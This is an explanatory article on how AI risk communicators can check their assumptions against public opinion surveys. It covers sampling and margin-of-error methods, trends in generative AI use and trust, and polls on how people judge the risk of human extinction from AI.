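# Using public opinion surveys to check assumptions in AI risk communication

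## How a survey can test a communicator's assumption

AI risk communication is the work of explaining to people outside the field what could go wrong with artificial intelligence, from job losses and fraud to human extinction caused by advanced AI. Nearly all the journalists, campaigners, researchers and officials who do this work rely on guesses about their audience, for example that most people have tried a chatbot or that talk of extinction sounds to them like science fiction. Pollsters have now asked the public about AI so often that communicators can check many of these guesses against published figures.

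The check takes four steps:

1. Write the assumption as a claim about a named population, precise enough that a survey could show it to be false.
2. Find a survey question that measures the claim, and read its exact wording and answer options.
3. Check who answered, how the pollster reached them, and when.
4. Keep the assumption, change it or drop it.

The assumption "my audience has used a chatbot" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify the audience and "used" could mean once in 2023 or every morning. A communicator who writes for retired Americans might restate it as "most Americans aged 65 and over use AI chatbots". For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Only 23% of those aged 65 and over said yes, so this communicator should drop the assumption.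 A communicator writing for adults under 30 could keep it, since 66% of them said yes, but about a third of that audience would still not be chatbot users. Among all US adults the figure was 49%, so a claim about them should say "about half" instead of "most".

The date of a survey matters too. Pew's figure for all adults in 2024 was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The older wording also counts people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so the growth since then is probably real.

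Similar questions about AI use can produce very different figures. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% said in June and July that they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. Both figures are consistent with Pew's finding that half of adults say they do not use chatbots, because people can encounter AI in other ways. For example, 38% of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results.

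### Who does the asking

Four organisations supply much of the relevant polling, and each has its own reasons for asking. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, studies generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. Its researchers wrote the questions and interpreted the answers for *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI*, published in 2024, while the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country. Reuters News provided seed funding and the Thomson Reuters Foundation provided core funding. A large part of the questionnaire concerns AI in the news.

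YouGov is a commercial pollster that publishes its own polls. In one of these, a May survey for The Economist, 51% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25% were optimistic (YouGov, 2026). YouGov also does fieldwork for others, including CBS News (2026). A "YouGov poll" may therefore contain somebody else's questions, so it helps to check who wrote them.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in the effective altruism movement, has polled Americans on AI policy and on the risk of human extinction from AI. Many people in the movement rank that risk among the world's most serious problems.

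The AI Policy Institute conducts polls on AI regulation and also argues for it. It describes itself as an independent research organisation, but it also publishes policy proposals, and its founder and director, Daniel Colson, separately runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy and lobbying group. The institute's home page shows poll percentages next to an argument for government oversight.

A stake in a survey's result is more likely to affect which questions a pollster asks, which rival positions it offers and which result reaches the headline than to make a percentage false. A communicator should therefore read the questionnaire before the press release.

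### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

A probability sample is drawn at random from a population, so that each member has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac does this by dialing random telephone numbers. Pew recruits a standing panel by post from random home addresses and then surveys its members online. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to take online surveys, often for pay, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes. The pollster then picks respondents from this pool to match the population. YouGov uses opt-in panels, as does the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters reached through a supplier called Cint.

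However respondents are recruited, some groups will be underrepresented. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If people over 65 make up a fifth of adults but a tenth of the sample, each of them counts double. But weighting corrects only for the traits included in the weights. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. If people who join survey panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, these weights won't correct for that difference, which matters especially for a question about chatbot use. The Reuters Institute also warns that online samples tend to miss people who are offline and include too many who are well educated and politically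 active.

(Asking a chatbot to play the audience is no way around any of this. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports that AI-simulated respondents do a poor job of estimating public opinion, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.)

The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would usually move a survey figure. At the customary 95% level it is

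margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √(design effect)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* the number of respondents. Pollsters usually report the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. It is there because a sample in which some people count double and others count half holds less information than its size suggests.

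Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. The first part of the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying by √1.67, about 1.29, gives 3.5, in line with the 3.48 that Annenberg reports. For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters, the first part gives 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2. Solving the formula for the design effect gives (4.2/3.1)², which implies a value of about 1.85. The poll therefore has about as much random error as a simple random sample of 540 people.

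Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. Annenberg had 213 respondents under 30, and with the same design effect, their figures have a margin of error of nearly 9 points. Changes over time are also uncertain. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect the country badly fell from 41.9% to 39.5% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so a communicator can't conclude from it that opinion has softened.

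These calculations depend on random selection. In an opt-in panel, nobody knows each person's chance of being selected, so the Reuters Institute doesn't compute a conventional margin of error and instead treats differences of 2 points or less as meaningless. CBS News and the AI Policy Institute do publish a margin of error for their opt-in samples. That margin describes random error, assuming the sample is otherwise sound, and excludes any bias from who signed up or how honestly they answered.

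That bias can be large. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by YouGov for The Economist found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The following month, Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same format. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of under-30s agreed. Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

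Bogus respondents can inflate a rare answer much more than a common one. Suppose a share *b* of respondents are bogus and all of them say yes, while a share *p* of the honest ones do. The poll will then show (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*. If *p* is 3%, a *b* of just 17.5% produces a result of 20%. The same contamination would raise a true 80% only to 83.5%. Surveying 100,000 people would shrink the margin of error to 0.3 points but would not reduce this bias. So an opt-in poll finding that a small minority of young adults holds some startling view about AI deserves much more suspicion than one finding that four-fifths of all adults want a safety rule.

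This evidence does not justify rejecting every opt-in poll. The political scientist John Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 US presidential election, and that YouGov's samples are better than those of other opt-in vendors. The AI Policy Institute offers as a check a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated a set of the institute's questions and got similar results. The match is some reassurance about the institute's supplier, but it is weaker evidence about any bias that the two opt-in panels share.

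### What the answer options do

Even with a perfect sample, a survey's results depend on how the question is asked. Asking people whether they agree or disagree with a statement invites acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Pew's researchers describe this bias as strongest in people who have no opinion or find the question confusing. Pollsters often use a forced choice instead, which asks respondents to pick between two opposed positions, usually with a "not sure" option. This removes the bias, but the result then depends on which alternative is offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban on local data centres was 57% against one alternative and 38% against another. If a question includes a middle option, such as "equal amounts of harm and good", both people with mixed feelings and people who would rather not think about the question can choose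 it.

Max Roser, founder of the data publication Our World in Data, compared five US surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) to see how much such choices matter. He included only surveys with probability samples and published wording. The five were the Annenberg survey; the Quinnipiac survey; Pew's June survey, reported in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026); Gallup's survey with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); and the October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

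| Survey | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
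| ABC News | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

In the surveys that offered a middle answer, more than a third of respondents chose it, and the positive share never passed 18%. In the surveys without one, the positive share was 34% or 42%. The negative share differs less between the two groups of surveys. This suggests, but only weakly, that many people who choose the middle answer would lean mildly favourable if they had to pick a side. The questions also differ in subject, so a proper test would ask two random halves of one sample the same question and offer the middle answer to only one half. Still, a communicator could cite a sound survey to say that pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one, or another to say by about four to three.

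More Americans were negative than positive under all five wordings in the table, but a majority were negative under only three. "Most Americans have a negative view of AI" should therefore become "more Americans are negative about AI than positive".

Even that version applies only to AI in general. But respondents in the ABC News poll split 50% to 49% on whether AI is good or bad for them personally, and in the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research while 16% expected a negative one. A negative balance also doesn't mean that people feel only worry. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern in separate questions, and 35% of Americans were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned.

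An outdated assumption or the wrong sample would mislead a communicator most about age. In 2024, Pew found that 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those 65 and over, so it was fair to conclude that young people were relaxed about AI. By June 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%. In Annenberg's summer survey and the ABC News poll, younger adults were more negative than older ones. Yet the AI Policy Institute's opt-in poll, also from June, found concern among 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those 65 and over. Differences in question wording and age bands, and the poll's restriction to likely voters, may explain part of the discrepancy. But Pew has found opt-in samples especially unreliable for two groups, young adults and Hispanic adults, so the random samples are the better guide on this point.

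## What people have heard of, use and trust

Most polls on AI measure opinion once, but the Reuters Institute has run much the same survey three times, so its figures also show how long an assumption about the public stays true. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen designed the first wave, which ran from 28 March to 30 April 2024 in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. YouGov drew each country's sample of about 2,000 people from its opt-in panels, using quotas and weights for age, gender, region and political leaning.

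### How "few people use these tools" went out of date

In spring 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, around half of the respondents had heard of it, from 41% in Argentina to 61% in Denmark. The share who had heard of none of the popular AI tools on the list ranged from 19% in Japan to 30% in the UK. Between 1% (Japan) and 7% (US) used ChatGPT daily, and many of the people who had tried generative AI had done so only once or twice. Among those aged 18 to 24, 56% had tried ChatGPT, compared with 16% of those aged 55 and over. But just over half of the young users used it once a month or less.

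People had little experience with generative AI and few firm opinions about it. On questions about its impact, between a third and half of respondents chose a middle option or "don't know". A communicator in 2024 could reasonably assume that few people used these tools and open a leaflet with a paragraph explaining what a chatbot was.

YouGov surveyed the same six countries again between 5 June and 15 July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway, with fieldwork from 14 August to 28 September, but compared results over time only for the original six. Simon (2026) reported the main result in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab, which put weekly use of standalone systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and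 Gemini at 51%.

| Average across the original six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used it in the past week to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| … to answer factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| … to get advice | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| … to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

To check the assumption against these figures, a communicator could restate it as "fewer than a quarter of adults in these countries use generative AI in a given week". That was true in 2024, when 18% did, but false by the summer of 2025, when 34% did. If use grew steadily between the two surveys, the share passed a quarter around October 2024, six months after the first survey. By 2026 it had reached half.

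The gap between 51% and half is too small to mean anything in these samples, so the safe wording is "about half of adults use generative AI every week". That wording will also go out of date. Weekly use rose by 16 percentage points between the first two waves and by 17 between the next two. Each gap was a little over 14 months, so use grew by roughly 1.2 points a month. At that pace, a year-old figure is about 14 points too low. Growth must slow eventually, but it had not slowed by September 2026.

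The rise also appears outside YouGov's panels. According to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), a release from Finland's national statistics office, the share of people aged 16 to 89 who had used generative AI rose from 41% to 58% in one year.

The level of use is less certain than the trend. In the US, Simon reports weekly use of 49%. Pew's random sample, questioned half a year earlier, found that the same share of Americans used chatbots at all. Weekly users are only some of all users, so the weekly figure should be clearly lower. Use probably grew in those six months, but people who join online panels probably also use AI more than other people do. This bias would inflate all three waves similarly, so it is a bigger problem for the claim of "about half" than for "nearly three times as many as in 2024".

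Averages across countries and ages also hide differences between audiences. In the US, 31% of people already used generative AI weekly in 2024, so an American communicator who assumed "fewer than a quarter" was already wrong then. The assumption still holds among the oldest people. In Finland, just over one in ten people aged 75 to 89 had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 85% of those aged 16 to 24.

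The 2024 and 2025 reports both give 24% as the share of people who had used generative AI to get information, but the 2024 figure counts people who had *ever* done so and the 2025 figure counts people who had done so in the past week. The weekly share more than doubled, from 11% to 24%, which a reader comparing only the headline figures would miss.

### What people use it for, and what they don't

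Getting information overtook making text, images and other media as the leading use of AI in 2025, and has pulled further ahead since, but news is a small part of it. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report is based this year on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use for news did not rise in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. So communicators who want to reach the public through the news have no reason yet to think that chatbots have replaced it.

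Use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on a user's behalf, is about where chatbot use was in 2024 or 2025. Across the nine countries of the 2026 wave, 67% of respondents had not used an agent in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had only experimented. For now, a warning about what agents might do therefore has to begin by explaining what they are. Because the question covered only one week, it doesn't show that two-thirds of people have never used an agent.

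Estimates of AI agent use depend on how a survey counts people who have only experimented with them. Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (2026), a survey with Amazon Web Services among its partners, reports that 26% of Swedes use AI agents. That is nearly double the 14% who used one for a real task in the nine countries, but almost the same as the 27% who used one for any purpose.

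### Whose trust, and in what

Reuters Institute figures can support both "people trust AI" and "people don't trust AI", because the surveys measure several different things under the name "trust".

Users mostly trust the answers they get. According to Simon, 75% of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers in the 2026 wave, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice and 72% of those who had asked for news. These percentages leave out everyone who doesn't use AI for the purpose, including people who avoid it because they distrust it. Since 18% of the public in the six core countries asked AI factual questions in a given week, only about one adult in seven both did so and trusted the answers. In 2024, the only wave for which the institute describes the strength of users' trust, more users said they "somewhat" trusted the answers than said they "strongly" trusted them.

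The public as a whole is more reserved. In 2025, 29% of people in the six countries said they trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini and 12% trusted Microsoft's Copilot. The share who trusted ChatGPT exceeded the share who distrusted it by 12 points, so about 17% distrusted it and more than half took neither side or had not heard of it. The UK was the only country where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

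The Digital News Report shows how much the choice of group changes the result. Worldwide, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. Among users it is 44% and among non-users 17%. The overall figure has to be an average of the other two, and it comes out at 20% only if users make up about a ninth of the sample:

0.11 × 44% + 0.89 × 17% ≈ 20%

The general public's low trust thus reflects almost entirely the views of people who don't use chatbots for news. If many of them started, overall trust could rise without any existing user becoming more trusting, although later users may well be warier than early ones.

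Even among users, only 44% trusted news from chatbots in general, compared with 72% who trusted the news they had got from AI in the 2026 wave. The two surveys cover different countries, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in questions may also matter, since people can trust the answers they asked for and received while doubting chatbot news in general.

In 2024, around half of respondents in most of the six countries trusted scientists and healthcare professionals to use AI responsibly. For most other sectors the figure was below 40%, and for the news media it ranged from 12% in the UK to 30% in Argentina and the US. The next year the institute instead asked whether each sector's use of AI would make people's own dealings with that sector better or worse. On average, 29% expected better and 22% expected worse. Pessimists outnumbered optimists only for the news media, government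 and politicians. Because the question changed, the two sets of figures can't show whether trust in any sector rose or fell.

Healthcare and science did well both times, and they did again in 2026. According to reading notes on the 2026 report posted on Fabio Giglietto's research site, Simon and colleagues found the public optimistic about the use of AI by scientists, healthcare and AI companies. People were pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media and the news media, mainly because they saw them as dishonest. The result for AI companies is a reason for campaigners to doubt that their audience already sees these companies as villains. However, it covers only how the companies use AI, not whether people think they should supervise themselves. Similarly, people who trust scientists to use AI well may not believe a scientist who warns about it.

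### Convenience, knowledge and mood

When users in the 2026 survey chose their reasons for using chatbots, 64% picked the convenience of a faster and easier answer and 56% picked being able to converse with the system. Only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. These answers give little support to the assumption that people use chatbots because they think them accurate. A communicator who assumes this might also expect that publicising errors would put people off.

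That 21% is compatible with the three-quarters who trust the answers, since a source can be reliable enough without being better than the alternatives. In 2025, one respondent trusted AI search summaries because they were "usually close to what I'm looking for". Others treated the summary as a first pass and checked it elsewhere when the subject was health or politics. Trust still matters somewhat, because people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. But people who value speed and already expect some mistakes may not care about a list of chatbot errors. Only a message test could establish whether such a list changes anyone's behaviour.

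In the 2026 wave, people who knew more about AI used it slightly less and trusted it slightly less than others with the same awareness of AI systems. This doesn't support another common assumption, that people are wary of AI because they don't understand it. Simon and colleagues measured knowledge with SAIL4ALL, an existing AI literacy test of 52 true-or-false statements in five areas. They gave each respondent only some of the statements, a method known as matrix sampling, which keeps the questionnaire short while still covering every statement. People who scored higher had also heard of more AI systems. Giglietto's site attributes their slightly lower use and trust, at the same level of awareness, to knowledge of AI's limitations.

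The effect is small, and a correlation can't show that teaching people about AI would make them more cautious. But the finding is evidence against assuming that people are wary of AI because they know little about it. Polls that ask people to rate their own knowledge can't replace a test like this one. In Insight Intelligence's survey, 57% of Swedes said they knew a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2018, but their increased confidence may reflect familiarity with chatbots more than an understanding of how they work or fail.

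The 2026 wave found heavy users of AI much more optimistic than people who never use it. This comparison at a single moment suggests that using AI might make people feel better about it. In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen thought that wider use would probably move opinion in a "more grounded and cautiously optimistic direction". So far, the evidence over time counts against that forecast. Between the 2024 and 2025 waves, weekly use in the US rose by 5 points, while the share of Americans who expected generative AI to make society better fell by 6 and the share who expected it to make society worse rose by 7.

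In Sweden, weekly use of AI reached 70% in 2026, up 14 points in a year, and the share of people who believe AI gives them correct information rose by 18 points. Yet attitudes to AI were more negative than at any time since the survey began in 2018, and worries about AI in warfare and superintelligence had returned. Insight Intelligence attributes this to more negative news coverage, which is plausible but untested. Whatever the cause, risk communicators have no good reason to assume that frequent users have stopped worrying about AI.

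### What these surveys miss

The samples leave out adults who are offline. If 5% of adults were offline and none of them used AI, a figure of 51% among internet users would become about 48% of all adults. The six-country averages also give each country roughly equal weight, so a Dane counts for far more than an American. The national figure is therefore better for a national audience.

People can also only report AI that they notice. Fletcher and Nielsen warned in 2024 that respondents would think of products sold as AI, such as ChatGPT, and overlook AI inside other services. Those services now reach more people than chatbots do. In the 2026 wave, 57% of respondents said they had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week, and 25% had come across AI features on their devices.

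People can also report seeing AI when they haven't. In the 2025 wave, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week, although Google, which had 89% of the French search market, had not yet launched its AI summaries there. Some of these respondents used Bing, which had about 5% of the market, and others may have counted a chatbot as a search engine, but some had probably mistaken an ordinary result for AI.

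Most of the nine countries surveyed are rich, and all have widespread internet access. Across the 48 markets in the Digital News Report, growth in the use of chatbots for news came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Habits in the nine countries are therefore a poor guide to habits in those places.

The most serious limit for AI risk communication is the choice of subject, because the institute's questions about harm concern everyday matters. In 2024, for instance, people who expected generative AI to worsen job security outnumbered those who expected an improvement by 18 points, while for healthcare the optimists led by 36. These results don't show what people think about extinction risk. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice every morning and trusts its answers may believe that a more advanced system could end humanity, or may never have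 considered it.

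## What people say about extinction risk, and how wording changes it

Polls about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the end of humanity, measure four things. Concern is how troubled people say they are by the possibility, and likelihood is how probable they think it is. Rank is where they place AI among other things that could end humanity. Priority is whether they think the world should treat reducing the risk as important. A person can rate one of these high and another low. For example, someone can think extinction from AI is unlikely and still want reducing the risk to be a priority, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

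Headline writers often confuse how likely people think a risk is with how afraid they are of it. In September 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Seeing a moderate risk is a judgement about likelihood, which people can make without feeling terror.

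### Concern

The question with the longest record is YouGov's. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will cause ..." Of those asked, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

Just before this, the same people had answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Either could have made them anxious. YouGov therefore ran a follow-up from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. It dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to after the one on extinction, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction as well. It also let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and asked only the others how concerned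 they were. The result was almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions had probably not created the concern.

The follow-up asked about likelihood separately:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
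| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also caused more concern than AI, which came fifth of the nine causes.

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a Rethink Priorities report, Elsey and Moss (2023) objected to the wording of the concern question. Respondents could take it to ask how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Suppose one person puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2. Both might answer "very concerned", the first only because the outcome would be so terrible. A communicator who reads "concerned" as "expects it to happen" would badly misjudge the first person.

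YouGov's figures partly support the objection. Many more people thought an act of God likely than were concerned about one, so concern clearly isn't just another word for likelihood. Perhaps some believers don't dread such an act. For AI, the two totals nearly match, so there is no sign that the ambiguity inflated the 46%. But the totals could match even if the people who were concerned weren't the same people who thought extinction from AI likely.

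Elsey and Moss avoided the problem by asking about likelihood and everyday worry in separate questions. On 14 April 2023 they surveyed 2,444 US adults from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and adjusted the results to match the population. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, while fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Yet in the same month, nearly half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity.

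Rethink Priorities has since repeated the worry question in Pulse, a recurring survey. Of about 5,600 US adults surveyed between February and April 2025, 19% said they didn't worry at all, 37% worried "only a little bit" and 29% worried a fair amount. The share who worried little or not at all had fallen from 72% to 56% in two years, though most of that change had happened by the summer of 2024. Pulse's report on AI doesn't compare worry about AI with worry about other issues, so communicators can't use it to judge whether AI troubles people more or less than prices or crime.

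Survey respondents rated several objections to AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The average was 1.4 for a statement about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and 1.2 for one about severe dangers from AI. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. Communicators therefore have little reason to assume that an audience worried about bias will resent hearing about catastrophe.

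Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove concern about extinction either. In YouGov's April follow-up, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of this, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned and only 30% of those 65 and over. In a YouGov poll from late 2024 covered by the trade site MarketingProfs, 36% of people overall were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

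### How naming a threat changes concern

Early in its April follow-up, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than were later concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. That is odd, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity has a reason to fear the end of humanity. YouGov compares this result to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

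The same thing seems to have happened in 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about AI specifically, and 45% were concerned. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure, because AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies. Naming a threat brings it to mind, so communicators can't assume that people who express concern when prompted were already thinking about the threat.

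The highest figure comes from a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University released on 30 September 2026. In that poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", or 73% in all. That is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure, and several differences between the polls probably contributed to the gap.

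The wording is one. A threat to survival that *could potentially* arise is a much weaker claim than AI that *will* cause the end of the human race, so more people can be concerned about it. Another is the treatment of people without an opinion. In YouGov's spring poll 18% answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents fell outside its four answers. Leaving out the unsure would raise YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%:

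45 / (100 − 18 + 1) ≈ 54%

(The extra 1 comes from the published percentages, which add up to 101.) Even if every unsure person had chosen "concerned", the figure would have been 63%, 10 points short. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, since Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Some of the 73% who were concerned about survival may therefore have been thinking of human attackers rather than AI acting on its own.

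### Likelihood

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) described an October 2025 poll for Yahoo as showing that most Americans think "AI will destroy humanity one day". According to the full results (YouGov, 2025), 1,770 US adults were asked from 23 to 27 October how likely several predictions were to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", which YouGov reports as a total of 53% because of rounding. The remaining 47% thought it unlikely.

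The published table for this question has no "not sure" column, though most other questions in the survey have one. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so even the claim of a majority is uncertain. The phrase "at some point in the future" could mean the next decade or the next million years.

The time limit in a question strongly affects how many people call extinction likely, so a likelihood figure means little without it. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov question from the same month set no time limit and got 44%. Part of the gap between the two surveys may come from their different panels and answer scales, but the rise from 9% to 22% came from one sample using one scale.

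"Somewhat likely" is also weaker than it sounds. In YouGov's April 2023 follow-up, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% thought the same of an act of God. These add up to 132%, so at least 32% of respondents must have said both. Because humanity can be wiped out only once, nobody can consistently think both causes are more likely than not to do it. For many of these people, "somewhat likely" must have meant something closer to "could happen".

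Asking for a percentage avoids vague words, but the average answer can be misleading. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up, and about half of adults answered 15% or less. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. Reporting that "Americans put the risk at 26%" would therefore misrepresent most adults' answers, and Rethink Priorities advises showing the whole distribution instead.

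Later polls also differ. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, about half the Yahoo figure.

### Rank

Elsey and Moss asked their 2,444 respondents to compare threats by picking the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% of adults chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Climate change, asteroid impact and pandemics (8%) also ranked above AI.

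That 4% includes only people who think AI is more likely to cause extinction than anything else on the list. It excludes anyone who believes AI could cause extinction but thinks nuclear war is even slightly more likely to.

In YouGov (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult citizens from 14 to 16 August, respondents could choose up to three causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, and "robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%. The AI figure is four times that of 2023, but the two aren't directly comparable because respondents could choose more causes in 2025. They made about 208 choices per 100 people, so AI received roughly 8% of all choices. That is still double the 2023 figure, but the polls also offered different lists of causes, and no calculation can correct for that.

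AI's rank also depends on how much people worry about other threats. In the August poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This gap may reflect different views on climate change rather than greater fear of AI among Republicans, since 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Elsey and Moss had noticed a similar pattern two years earlier.

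### Priority, and why some people disagree

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that many prominent AI researchers and executives signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In the same June survey that asked for percentages, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, it estimated that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

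The two results are reassuringly similar, but both formats invite acquiescence bias. The statement also combines three claims: that AI could cause extinction, that reducing the risk deserves effort, and that the risk belongs alongside nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies.

It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports these reasons, some of which overlapped:

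| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about 7% of all respondents disagreed and gave as a reason that AI would not cause extinction. Many others objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person might still support action on AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with other threats could provoke a backlash, but notes that its data don't show this, since people can reject the comparison and still worry about AI.

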